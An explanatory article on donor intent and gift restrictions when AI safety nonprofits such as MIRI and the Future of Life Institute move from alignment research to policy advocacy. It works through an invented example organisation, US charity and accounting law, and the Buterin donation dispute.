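# Donor intent when an AI safety organization changes its strategy

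## What are a mission, a theory of change and a restricted gift?

Donor intent is what a donor meant a gift to achieve, even if nobody wrote it down or it doesn't bind the charity. Universities, hospitals and museums have argued with donors over it for centuries. It is now an issue for AI safety organizations, nonprofits that work to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Many of them raised money to pursue that goal in one way, and some have since changed their approach, most often from technical research to public advocacy and policy. Donors who paid for the research may feel that the organization has broken a promise. Whether it has depends on the terms of their gifts and on what changed.

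The Larkfield Institute, an invented example, is a California nonprofit corporation independent of every AI company. Its articles of incorporation, the founding document it filed with the state, give its purpose as "to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence." From 2020 to 2025 it raises money for alignment research, and 24 of its 30 staff do that work. In 2026 its directors conclude that the research will not succeed before AI systems become dangerous. They keep six researchers on alignment and move the other 18 to policy and public communication. Nobody has taken money for personal use, and the directors sincerely believe in the new plan. Two real organizations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute, have made broadly similar changes.

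Alignment research is technical work on getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, and on detecting when they do not. In one branch, interpretability, researchers examine the inner workings of a trained model to learn how it produces its outputs. A safety organization's advocacy can include briefing legislators, drafting proposed rules, writing for the press or campaigning for limits on AI development. Research and advocacy need different staff and budgets, and US tax law limits how much lobbying a charity may do.

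### Purpose, theory of change and program

A charity can change course at three levels. The most fundamental is its charitable purpose, the aim stated in its governing documents, which limits what all its money may be used for. People usually call this the "mission," although the mission statement on a charity's website is often narrower or grander than the purpose in its articles. The second level is its theory of change, its account of how its activities will bring about its goal. The least fundamental level is its programs, the projects that staff run from day to day.

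Before 2026, Larkfield's theory of change was roughly that researchers would find reliable ways to align AI systems, Larkfield would publish them, the leading companies would adopt them, and the risk would fall. Its main program was an interpretability laboratory. The new theory is that officials and voters will come to understand the danger, governments will limit the most dangerous development, and the risk will fall. Its main programs are now a policy office and a press team. Both theories aim to reduce the same risk, and Larkfield's articles have not changed.

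A program can also change while the theory of change stays the same. If Larkfield had closed the interpretability laboratory and hired mathematicians to work on proofs of safety, it would still have been relying on research.

Purpose is the level that matters most in law. Brody (2004), in *The Legal Framework for Restricted Gifts*, writes that a change of activity within a given purpose is not a change of purpose, but adds that the line is sometimes unclear. On her account, a college should be able to close a department without asking a court or a state official. As a clear change of purpose, she cites a Massachusetts court's example of a home for abandoned animals whose board turns it over to vivisection. Larkfield looks much more like the college closing a department, but a California case that Brody describes gives its directors reason for caution. In 1964 the state's supreme court allowed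 three of the 26 directors of a college of osteopathic medicine, a separate medical tradition, to go to trial against their colleagues, who had amended the articles so that the college could teach conventional medicine. Both factions wanted to train doctors, but the court held that whether the new teaching departed from the college's charitable purpose was a question of fact for trial.

How broadly the founders wrote the purpose therefore matters a great deal. Had Larkfield's articles read "to conduct technical research on AI alignment," the move to advocacy would have changed the organization's purpose, and the directors would have had to amend the articles first. Even then, they could not have spent money Larkfield already held on advocacy. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Charitable Trust Doctrine* explains that, under this doctrine, a charity may use a gift only for the purposes it had declared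 when it accepted the gift, even if the donor attached no terms.

### Kinds of gift

The terms of each gift determine how freely a charity can spend the money on a new strategy within its purposes. By default, a gift is unrestricted, and the charity may spend it on anything its purposes allow. WeConservePA's *Restricted Gifts*, a guide for conservation charities, gives this as the general rule. *Honoring Donor's Intent*, a summary from the law firm Taft, adds that most donors give this way and trust the organization to decide how to use the money.

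A charity must by law use a restricted gift for a stated purpose, at a stated time or in a stated way. Purpose restrictions matter most for Larkfield. Other restrictions concern timing. For example, a charity must keep an endowment invested for a set term or forever while it spends a permitted part of the returns. Brody also lists limits on geography and on how the charity invests.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes US accounting rules for companies and charities. Its *Presentation of Financial Statements of Not-for-Profit Entities* (2016) treats a gift as restricted when the donor specifies a use narrower than the limits that already follow from the charity's nature, its environment and the purposes in its articles. Larkfield's articles already limit it to reducing AI risk, so a gift "for Larkfield's work on reducing AI risk" is unrestricted, while a gift "for alignment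 research" is restricted. Brody points out that a charity can also create a restriction by what it says when it asks for money, and WeConservePA warns charities against doing so by accident.

People often confuse a restriction with a condition. A restriction governs what the charity does with the money, while a condition governs whether the charity gets or keeps it. For accounting purposes, a 2018 FASB update requires a condition to include both a barrier that the charity must overcome and a right for the donor to recover or withhold the money, according to VSCPA, a Virginia association of accountants. The accounting firm Sikich gives the example of a donor who funds an animal charity to find homes for at least 2,000 animals in a year, with monthly targets, and who may stop paying if the charity misses them. A single gift can carry both a restriction and a condition. Lawyers and donors also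 use "condition" loosely for any term of a gift, so a document's heading doesn't reliably show which kind of term it contains.

Some gift terms only express a hope. *Making Them and Breaking Them* (2017), a conference paper for nonprofit lawyers, advises checking whether a gift's terms are written as requirements, conditions, wishes or hopes, or as a term sheet that binds nobody. The record to check is the gift instrument, which sets the terms and can be a formal agreement, a letter or the charity's own appeal. If a wish is non-binding, the charity can decide whether to follow it, though ignoring it may still be a poor way to treat a donor.

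A board-designated fund is unrestricted money that the board, not a donor, has earmarked. FASB describes the limits as "self-imposed," and the board can lift them. From outside, such a fund can look like a restricted one. Someone who sees an "Alignment Research Fund" on Larkfield's website cannot tell from the name whether donors or directors set the limit.

The sample sentences below show that these categories are worded similarly, but they differ much more in practice after Larkfield's change of strategy. The last sample sentence comes from a board resolution because donors don't write those.

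| Type | Sample wording | Effect after Larkfield turns to advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted gift | "I give $5,000 to the Larkfield Institute for its general purposes." | Larkfield may spend it on policy work. |
| Restricted gift | "Larkfield shall use this grant of $4 million only for interpretability research." | Larkfield must keep it for interpretability unless someone with the power to do so changes the terms. |
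| Conditional gift | "We will pay $1 million if Larkfield publishes five alignment papers by December 31, 2027. If it does not, we owe nothing." | Larkfield gets nothing unless it publishes the papers. |
| Non-binding wish | "I hope this gift will support alignment research, but I leave the choice to the board." | Larkfield may spend it on policy work, knowing that the donor hoped for something else. |
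| Board-designated fund | "The board sets aside $2 million of unrestricted funds for research computing." | The board may vote to use it for something else. |

Restrictions are not always permanent. Some donors agree to release them, and a court can use a doctrine called cy pres to redirect a gift whose purpose has failed.

### What the accounts show

A charity's published accounts are the best quick way for outsiders to see how much money it can redirect. Net assets are what an organization owns minus what it owes. Under FASB's 2016 standard, US charities divide them into two classes, those with donor restrictions and those without. Older accounts have three classes because charities used to separate temporary restrictions from permanent ones, as the Journal of Accountancy notes. FASB merged those two, reasoning that changes in state law had blurred the difference.

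Accountants classify a new payment by asking a series of questions, which KPMG (2018) sets out as a chart. They ask whether the payment is really a purchase of goods or services and, if it is a gift, whether it has a condition. An unconditional gift is classed as restricted if the donor limited its purpose or timing, and as unrestricted otherwise. If the gift is conditional, the charity either records no revenue or treats the money as a liability until it meets the condition, according to the accounting firm Crowe.

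Suppose Larkfield has $10 million in net assets on the day its board votes. It reports the unspent $4 million interpretability grant as "with donor restrictions" and the other $6 million as "without donor restrictions," including the $2 million that the board had designated for computing. The conditional $1 million appears in neither class. The directors can spend the $6 million on the new strategy, but spending the $4 million on it would break the terms of the grant. As Larkfield pays its remaining interpretability researchers from the grant, it meets the restriction and moves the same amount out of the restricted class. Larkfield must also disclose in the notes to its accounts what the restrictions are and how much the board has designated for each purpose.

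A low restricted balance does not prove that donors gave without restrictions. Crowe describes an option that lets a charity record a restricted gift directly as unrestricted if it meets the restriction in the same period. The classes also reflect the judgment of the charity and its auditors. A donor who sent $50,000 after reading an appeal about research may believe the gift is restricted, while Larkfield's accountant has recorded it as unrestricted.

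### The parties

Larkfield's individual donors range from people who give $20 online to a few who give millions and negotiate terms. Private foundations are charities that typically get their money from one family or company and make grants to others. They tend to use written grant agreements, which makes their terms easier to find later.

Other money comes through donor-advised funds. The IRS, the federal tax agency, describes such a fund as an account at a charity called the sponsoring organization, which legally controls the money once the donor has paid in. The donor keeps only the privilege of advising on grants and investments. The Council on Foundations' *Legal Background on the Charitable Purpose of Donor-Advised Funds* traces this definition to a 2006 statute, under which the sponsor must own and control the account. In testimony on abuses of the system, the IRS gave the example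 of a donor who contributes $1 million, deducts all of it that year and recommends grants in later years. The sponsor must be free to disregard the recommendations. When a donor who chose Larkfield for its research "gives" to it through such a fund, the sponsoring organization makes the grant, using money the donor no longer owns.

A fiscal sponsor is also an intermediary between donor and project, but on the receiving side. It is an established charity that accepts gifts for a project without charitable status, such as a new research group that has not yet incorporated. In the most common arrangement, the project is legally part of the sponsor. If Larkfield had begun that way, its early donors would have given to the sponsor for Larkfield's work, and the sponsor's board would have been legally responsible for meeting the donors' terms.

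Larkfield's board of directors governs the charity and decides its strategy. Brody notes that nonprofit corporation statutes generally let the board amend the charitable purpose too, although some states require it to notify the attorney general or go to court.

The state attorney general polices all this. In California, the attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charities and can sue those that misuse charitable assets, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Releases Updated Guide for Charities* (2024). Brody writes that traditionally only the attorney general, not the donor, could sue over a charity's misuse of a restricted gift. This rule became much better known when Elon Musk sued OpenAI over its departure from the nonprofit plan he had helped to fund. The people a charity exists to help, who in Larkfield's case are more or less everyone,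 usually cannot sue either.

### A plan that donors relied on

People gave to Larkfield because of its plan, which is the first reason to hold it to that plan. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1819, in a passage that Brody quotes, that "a great inducement to charitable gifts" is the donor's conviction that the terms will never change. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Protecting Donor Intent* makes a similar argument today, that charities that respect donor intent earn trust, and trust brings in more gifts. It also complains of growing mission drift, meaning movement away from the purpose or method for which an organization was founded or funded. Larkfield's critics would call its change of strategy mission drift, but its directors would disagree, because they think they kept to the purpose and dropped a method that was failing.

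The directors also have a serious argument for being free to change strategy. A research plan depends on estimates of how hard a problem is and how much time remains to solve it, and for AI both estimates can change within months. Brody argues that society depends on a charity's directors to notice changed circumstances and act on them. If the law tied them too closely to the original mission, she warns, they might find it "legally safer to continue the course while the organization deteriorates." Restrictions on gifts can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. *Restricted Charitable Gifts*, an article in the Albany Law Review, observes that a charity may be unable to move restricted money to purposes it has come to prefer.

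But a board's belief that it has learned something is weak evidence that it has. Brody's paper also discusses a 1999 case about the sale of a New York hospital's assets, in which the court worried that a board in financial trouble would find "reprioritization" of its mission more attractive than the hard work of preserving it. Safety organizations face a similar temptation if advocacy is easier to fund than research.

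Donors to the same organization may give for different reasons. One Larkfield donor may have cared only about the goal and would be angry if the directors continued research they no longer believed in. Another may have chosen Larkfield because she thought public campaigns about AI did more harm than good, so her money would now be paying for something she opposes. If both gifts were unrestricted, Larkfield records them the same way in its accounts.

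## What happened when MIRI and the Future of Life Institute turned to advocacy?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) are US nonprofits that work to prevent AI catastrophes, including human extinction. Both received very large gifts of cryptocurrency in 2021 and have since put much more effort into persuading governments and the public. MIRI told its supporters in 2020 that its main research program had failed, and it later had to ask them to fund the new strategy, which FLI has not needed to do. FLI's largest donor, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, publicly objected in 2026 to how FLI had changed, but FLI had already held his money for years.

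### MIRI's changes of strategy

MIRI has changed its plan so often that what donors thought they were funding depends on the year they gave. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He later decided that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the organization turned to alignment. Malo Bourgon, now its chief executive, describes its goal throughout as making sure that the long-term future goes well, which is broad enough to cover both speeding up AI and trying to stop it.

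From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mainly built communities of people interested in clear reasoning and in existential risks, meaning dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that the organization then sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, took its present name, and from 2013 put less effort into public outreach and more into mathematical research. This shift was the opposite of its recent one, and a donor who had liked the outreach could have complained of mission drift then.

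In 2017 MIRI started a more engineering-heavy research program and kept much of the work private. It wanted to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the gradual error-correction that developers use to train today's models. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then executive director, wrote that the program had "largely failed," in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI told subscribers in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), explaining that progress had been slower than expected and that it was looking for approaches with better odds. Because so much of the research was private, donors had little way to check Soares's conclusion or to reach it sooner themselves.

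MIRI spent the next two years without a settled plan. It continued some of its research on a smaller scale, including its older mathematical work on how an ideal reasoner should think and act, and published more about why it thought the situation looked so bad. In 2023 it settled on a new strategy, which Bourgon announced in January 2024. The first objective was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better. The second was to communicate with a broad audience, mostly in support of the first. Research remained a third objective, probably with lower priority.

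Bourgon explained that MIRI's staff no longer expected alignment researchers to succeed in time and had become slightly more hopeful about advocacy. OpenAI's models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected, and in a fall 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median forecast was that AI with general human-level abilities would arrive in nine years. The public had also reacted better than they had feared. An article by Yudkowsky in TIME, which argued for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week. Late in 2023 Bourgon attended a US Senate forum on AI risk, which the majority leader opened by asking everyone present how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. "Policy efforts like this seem very unlikely to save us," Bourgon wrote, but he thought every alternative MIRI knew of looked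 worse.

He also defended changing course in general. If an old MIRI belief or strategy turns out to be wrong, he wrote, "we should just ditch the failed belief/strategy and move on." Anyone who donated after reading that had fair warning that the advocacy might not last either. Donors who funded research in 2017 had no such statement to read, although MIRI's history already suggested that its strategy could change.

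The announcement included a dissent from someone inside MIRI, who accepted that the organization could help with communication and policy in the short term but argued that research was its greater comparative advantage in the longer run. The dissenter wanted technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards and sound ways of measuring whether an AI system meets them. They also expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from regulation within the next one to three years. Some readers of the announcement praised MIRI for its humility in dropping a plan that wasn't working, while one predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and put people off technical research.

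MIRI did adopt something close to one of the dissenter's proposals. Harlan Stewart, who revived MIRI's newsletter in 2024, reported that it was starting a team for technical AI governance, which studies the technical side of possible regulations and treaties. The team had two members, and MIRI hoped for five to eight by the end of the year. Some donors might be satisfied that this counts as research, but someone who had paid specifically for alignment research might not be, since the team designs rules for AI developers rather than trying to solve the alignment problem.

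### The gift that spanned the change

MIRI received its largest donation until then after the admission of failure but before the new strategy. *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced the gift on May 13, 2021, about five months after Soares's verdict. An anonymous cryptocurrency investor, who had given about $1 million in 2017, had sent 3,001 MKR, tokens that give their holders a vote in running MakerDAO, a financial project. MIRI sold them for $15,592,829. It could spend at most $2.5 million of this in each calendar year from 2021 to 2024, and the last $5,592,829 became available in 2025.

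MIRI called this arrangement a "time restriction" on what it "can spend," so by its own account the pacing was binding. The announcement summarizes the agreement without reproducing it, and mentions no purpose that the money had to serve. If the agreement set none, MIRI was free to spend each year's allowance on whatever strategy it had by then. About $8.1 million, just over half of the gift, became available in 2024 and 2025, after MIRI had announced its turn to policy.

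The pacing slowed MIRI's spending without giving the donor a chance to reconsider. MIRI already held all the money, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the donor could cancel the later years. A promise to send a new payment each January would have given the donor that chance, but the donor would then have had to sell the tokens personally or keep them and risk a fall in their value. It is also unclear whether this donor wanted a veto. They gave after MIRI had publicly given up on its main research effort and before it had chosen a replacement, which looks more like a bet on MIRI's judgment than on a particular plan. The donor has remained anonymous, so outsiders can't say what they thought of the plan MIRI eventually chose.

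The day before the announcement, Buterin had sent MIRI 1,050 ether, Ethereum's currency, worth $4,378,159. MIRI's announcement called his gift the third-largest contribution to its "research program," after a 2020 grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy and the anonymous donation. A critic could take that phrase as evidence that MIRI itself understood both crypto gifts as money for research. But MIRI wrote it after the gifts had arrived, so it cannot have persuaded either donor to give. MIRI may also have used the phrase loosely to mean the whole organization, most of whose work was research at the time.

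### Asking donors to pay for the new strategy

Because of the gifts of 2020 and 2021, MIRI didn't need its donors' approval when it changed direction. *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy*, a summary on the discussion site LessWrong, describes MIRI's funding in December 2020 as good and mentions that it would hold no winter fundraiser. MIRI didn't hold one again until December 2025. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, puts MIRI's 2021 revenue at $25.6 million, of which the two cryptocurrency gifts would account for almost four-fifths. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023.

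MIRI expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. In a funding update that December, it said it did not know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research in 2019 would also support its work on communication and policy. It invited those who would to say so, even if they weren't ready to give. MIRI thought the new strategy might be easier to fund than the old one because the argument for it was simpler and less technical. A critic of such changes would look for this kind of financial incentive, but MIRI also thought that fundraising might become harder and force it to scale back. When one reader objected that the update contained hardly any details of what MIRI had done that year, a member of its communications team replied that much of the effort had gone into hiring and preparation, and that it was reasonable for donors to wait for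 a proper appeal.

That appeal came a year later, with a target of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that individual supporters gave $1.8 million and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, matched $1.6 million of it. The total was 57 percent of the target but the most MIRI had ever raised in a fundraiser. Of roughly 350 donors, 155 had given before, and these returning donors provided 62 percent of the money. In early 2026 an anonymous donor added $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, added $10 million. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

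So a good number of MIRI's earlier supporters were willing to pay for advocacy. It is harder to tell how many were not, because MIRI gives no figure for past donors who did not give, and some of the 155 may have first given after the change. Moskovitz's gift is stronger evidence, because he and his wife, Cari Tuna, were the main funders of Open Philanthropy, whose $7.7 million grant in 2020 covered about 60 percent of MIRI's expected budget for that year and the next, according to Longterm Wiki. One of the largest funders of MIRI's research therefore chose to support it knowing that its strategy had changed. His $10 million was also about three-fifths of everything MIRI raised in the fundraiser and the months after it, while the 350 smaller donors provided about a ninth, so a small donor who withheld money in disapproval would have had little effect on MIRI's funding.

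These donors had some results to judge. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book that argues for an international halt, and MIRI's governance researchers have since drafted the kind of agreement MIRI wants. In the comments on *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser*, one reader asked why a rational funder should choose MIRI over other organizations. An employee, speaking only for themselves, called both the book and the older mathematical research a "slam dunk." The employee thought the failed research push had also been the right bet, though it had produced "(essentially) nothing."

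Counting readers and television appearances is much easier than finding out whether they changed a government's policy. MIRI set out to secure an international agreement to halt development, and no such agreement exists. MIRI rated its chances as poor from the start, so the lack of an agreement doesn't prove that the strategy was a mistake. Much like the donors of 2017, those of 2026 are paying for work that is unlikely to succeed and whose progress they can't easily measure.

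### Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, works on the dangers of AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. It was never purely a research organization. Elon Musk paid for its early grants to academics working on AI safety, but FLI's home page names the Asilomar AI governance principles, which came out of a 2017 conference, as its best-known work. FLI also published an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015 and released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about killer drones, in 2017. Anyone who looked into FLI before giving in 2021 would have found public campaigns as well as research grants.

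Shaurya Malwa (2026) describes the origin of Buterin's gift to FLI in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became...*, an article for the news site CoinDesk based on a post that Buterin published on X on March 13, 2026. The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him a huge quantity of tokens without asking, so that they could advertise that he owned half the supply. The tokens were soon worth more than $1 billion on paper. Buterin expected the price to collapse and hurried to get rid of them. He sold what he could and gave $50 million to GiveWell, which recommends charities. He then divided the remaining tokens equally between FLI and CryptoRelief, a fund that spent part of its share on medical facilities in India.

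FLI had shown Buterin a plan. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* reprints a passage of his post in which he calls it "a comprehensive roadmap" for reducing all the major existential risks, with further projects to promote peace and to help people find out what is true. He thought FLI would get $10 million to $25 million for the tokens because there were so few buyers, but it raised about $500 million.

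In *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*, a Politico investigation published almost three years after the gift, Brendan Bordelon (2024) described the size of FLI's funds as previously unreported. FLI then had only around two dozen employees. Bordelon's figure and Buterin's may measure different things, because US charities generally record donated property at its market value when they receive it, whereas Buterin was describing what FLI got by selling the gift.

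Buterin read the roadmap as the plan of an organization about to get perhaps $25 million, but FLI ended up with at least twenty times that, which affects how much the roadmap should count. A donor who knew he was giving $500 million might have asked for a written agreement or for payment in stages. FLI can reply that a roadmap written for the smaller sum could not have covered how to spend the larger one. Both points are fair, and they suggest that the two sides should have talked again in 2021, as soon as FLI had sold the tokens. It is not clear from Buterin's account whether they did.

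### The objection

In the opening lines reproduced in EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*, Buterin says he wrote because people kept mentioning his donation and connecting him to "various policy actions" that FLI takes. He wanted to set out how close he was to the organization and where he agreed and disagreed with it. So the harm he was trying to correct was partly to his reputation, and although he could not take back the money, he could stop people from treating it as an endorsement.

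Buterin then described what he saw as "an internal pivot," after which FLI made cultural and political action its primary method. According to Malwa, Buterin said FLI's reason was that AI with general human-level abilities was approaching fast, and FLI had to act aggressively to counter the lobbying budgets of the large AI companies. Buterin had raised his concerns with FLI several times before going public. FLI did not immediately respond to CoinDesk's request for comment.

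Most of the post was about whether the new strategy would work. He wrote that large pools of money behind coordinated political action "can easily lead to unintended outcomes," including solutions that are both authoritarian and fragile. His main example was FLI's approach to biological weapons, which relied on making AI models and DNA-synthesis machines refuse dangerous requests. He argued that people can get around such safeguards, and that those who depend on them may end up wanting to ban open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify) and then to help one trusted company dominate the world. He also expected governments to exempt their own national security agencies from any restrictions, although he thought those agencies were often a source of the danger.

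Buterin approved of some advocacy. He praised *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping humans in charge of AI whose backers include FLI, trade unions, Christian groups and the protest organization Pause AI. Building such a coalition is cultural and political action. He liked that it united people from different political camps and countries, whereas he complained that other FLI work would make enemies and concentrate power. This makes his case harder to classify as one of donor intent. He objected partly because he had paid for research and FLI was campaigning, but he also objected to which policies FLI campaigned for, and no roadmap in 2021 is likely to have settled that.

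Neither Malwa's account nor the passages in Bitcoinist show Buterin asking for the money back or accusing FLI of breaking an agreement. FLI's description of the gift gives him little basis for either, since the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page calls it "a major unconditional contribution." An unconditional gift can still be restricted to a particular purpose, but FLI probably means that this one had neither conditions nor restrictions. Buterin's account mentions none, only the plan that FLI had shown him.

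FLI presents its independence from donors as a virtue. According to the same page, Buterin has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions, and his gift lets it pursue its mission without depending on anyone. FLI takes no money from governments, large technology companies or companies trying to build general human-level AI. One past donor, Jaan Tallinn, does vote on its decisions as one of five directors, and he has sat on the board since the beginning. His influence comes from that seat, not from any terms attached to his gifts.

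FLI has continued its political work since Buterin's post. After the US midterm elections, its head of US policy, Michael Kleinman (2026), commented on the Senate results in *Statement*, under the headline "The pro-human movement is winning."

### Where FLI's money goes

FLI's accounts show how fast it has grown more clearly than they show the balance between research and advocacy. An earlier version of its finances page gives unaudited percentages for 2024, when it spent about $17 million. The current page gives audited figures for 2025, when it spent $46.2 million. The 2024 dollar amounts in this table were calculated by applying the percentages to the total.

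| Type of spending | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to other organizations | $8.3 million (49%) | $26.7 million (58%) |
| Contract and professional fees | $2.2 million (13%) | $6.5 million (14%) |
| Media and outreach | $1.9 million (11%) | $5.8 million (13%) |
| Personnel | $3.4 million (20%) | $5.0 million (11%) |
| Events and travel | $0.9 million (5%) | $1.7 million (4%) |
| Office and other | $0.3 million (2%) | $0.5 million (1%) |

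FLI's spending on media and outreach tripled in a year, which fits Buterin's description of an organization that is campaigning harder. Grants to other organizations also tripled and remained by far the largest item. But this doesn't show that FLI still spends most of its money on research, as it did in its early years, because the categories record how FLI spent the money and not what for. A grant can pay for a doctoral student's work on alignment or for another charity's advertising campaign, and outside contractors might be running a study or a petition.

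FLI kept supporting research after the gift. In 2021 it set up fellowships, named after Buterin, for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers working on AI existential safety. Its recent projects include the AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies on their safety practices, and campaigns such as Protect What's Human. Determining how far FLI has moved from its original approach would require reviewing its grants one by one and deciding whether projects like the index count as research or advocacy.

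### What the donors knew and what they could do

MIRI's donors were better informed than the Future of Life Institute's. From December 2020, anyone who read MIRI's updates knew that its main research program had failed and that it was looking for something else to do. MIRI shifted to advocacy during 2023 but didn't announce the change until January 2024. Its next fundraiser was almost two years later, which gave donors plenty of time to decide whether to give again. MIRI's announcements offered no choice to people who had already given.

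It is less clear when Buterin learned of FLI's change, because he gives no date for the "internal pivot." The public had a strong hint in March 2023, when FLI published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Buterin took his concerns to FLI's leaders several times, so he evidently had access that few donors have. But warning him earlier would have made little practical difference, because FLI had all the money from the start.

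Neither donor formally reserved much control. The anonymous donor controlled how quickly MIRI spent the money and, as far as MIRI has disclosed, nothing else. Buterin had seen a detailed plan, which is better evidence of his intentions than anything MIRI published about the anonymous gift, but FLI regards his donation as unconditional. He may still have cared how FLI used the money, since he was trying to give away a volatile asset before it crashed and negotiating terms would have taken time. The anonymous donor's arrangement shows that a gift of tokens can carry at least a simple restriction, since MIRI sold the tokens and then spent the cash over several years.

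A donor who has no legal claim can still refuse to give again. This is a serious check on an organization that lives on yearly donations, because it has to keep persuading its supporters that its current plan is a good one. MIRI's reserves freed it from this check for several years, and it chose its new strategy during that time. When the reserves ran down, it had to go back to its donors, who could then decide whether to fund the new strategy.

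An endowment can suspend that check for much longer. FLI uses part of Buterin's gift as an endowment. In 2024 it received $85,000 from individual and new donors, about 0.5% of its spending, and covered the rest from the endowment. If all those donors had left in protest, FLI could have carried on as before. It again did little fundraising in 2025 and made up the difference from what it calls "funds functioning as endowment." In US accounting, that phrase usually means a board-designated fund. If FLI uses it in that sense, its directors may spend the principal as well as the returns.

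FLI has a reasonable defense of this arrangement. A group that campaigns against some of the world's richest companies may have trouble raising money, and one that depends on a few funders may keep a failing plan for fear of losing them. If FLI had concluded that research was too slow while relying on donors who would pay only for research, it would have been locked into that strategy. The endowment prevents this, but it would just as easily let FLI continue a bad strategy, and it leaves five directors responsible for noticing the problem.

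Buterin can still choose where his new funding goes, and he has directed some of it to work closer to his own view of how to make a world with powerful AI safe. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports that his recent funding decisions include about $40 million for research on secure hardware and other systems to improve privacy and cybersecurity. FLI spent more than that in 2025 alone, mostly from money he had already given.

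## When does the law treat a gift as restricted?

The Future of Life Institute calls Buterin's gift unconditional, and MIRI described its anonymous cryptocurrency gift of 2021 as restricted only in time. A court could disagree with either description. It would normally start with the words of the gift instrument, then consider the charity's fundraising appeal and other communications around the gift. If none of these sets a limit, the charity must still use the gift for the purposes in its governing documents.

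### The words of the gift

In most US states, the law on charities' restricted funds is based on the *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* (UPMIFA, 2006), a model law drafted by NCCUSL, a conference of lawyers chosen by state governments. Under NCCUSL's comments on the act, only written terms bind the charity, although an email counts as writing, and a document is part of the gift instrument only if the donor and the charity both knew its terms, or should have known them, when the donor gave.

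The comments give two examples. If a donor sends money for a charity's general purposes, the articles of incorporation can clarify those purposes. If the donor sends a letter asking the charity to use the money for its "educational projects concerning teenage depression," the charity must spend it on those projects, even if its articles allow much broader purposes. A donor can restrict a gift without hiring a lawyer or using the word "restricted." Someone who sent Larkfield a check with a note reading "for your interpretability work" would have made a restricted gift.

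The Restatement (Third) of Trusts, an influential summary of US trust law, makes a similar distinction. Under a comment that Brody quotes, a gift to a hospital or university for its general charitable purposes does not create a trust, but a gift for a specific purpose, "such as to support medical research, perhaps on a particular disease," does, and the institution becomes its trustee.

Some state courts reject the idea that a restricted gift to a nonprofit corporation is a trust. A Florida appeals court held in 1999 that a gift for a specific project is a trust only if the parties expressly create one, because any other rule would cause "havoc" for charities. New York's highest court reasoned in 1939 that a charity cannot be a trustee for itself. But it also held that a charity may not take a gift for one purpose and spend it on another without a court's approval. Brody concludes that the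 states differ in theory but not in effect, because the charity must follow the restriction either way.

### The charity's appeal

Many small donors give through a web page without writing a letter, and that page may be the only written evidence of what their gift was for. The page matters legally in California because, under *Business and Professions Code section 17510.8*, a charity that accepts a contribution takes on a charitable trust and a duty to use contributions "for the declared charitable purposes for which they are sought." Legislators wrote the state's solicitation law because they were worried about fraud, and they found in *Business and Professions Code section 17510* that many fundraisers passed on little or none of the money they collected to any charity. Larkfield's directors did nothing like that, but section 17510.8 has no exception for a charity that changes its plans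 honestly.

It can be hard to tell which purpose a donation page declared. Suppose Larkfield's page in 2024 read, "Larkfield works to prevent an AI catastrophe. Our researchers study the inner workings of AI models. Please give today." Larkfield mentions only research, but it presents that research as its way of preventing a catastrophe and doesn't promise to spend the gift in any particular way. A court would probably treat preventing a catastrophe as the declared purpose and research as a description of current plans. If the page had read, "Your gift will pay for interpretability research," Larkfield would have stated a use for the money and would have to honor it. An appeal such as "Help us solve interpretability by 2030" falls between these two cases, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about it.

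A court decision about the March of Dimes, a fundraising campaign against polio, helps charities in these in-between cases. The charity behind the campaign had dropped the words "for Infantile Paralysis" from its name in June 1958 to reflect its new responsibilities, according to the trial court in *National Foundation v. First National Bank*. It then fought its chapter in Catawba County, North Carolina, over the proceeds of local campaigns. The trial judge gave the national charity control of the money but held that a public trust restricted it. On appeal, in *The National Foundation v. First National Bank of Catawba County* (1961), a federal court refused to confine the money to the advertised purpose. Judge Haynsworth's opinion for the court, in a passage quoted by Brody, found no basis in the campaign's publicity for inferring that donors had meant to stop the charity from changing its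 plans to become more effective.

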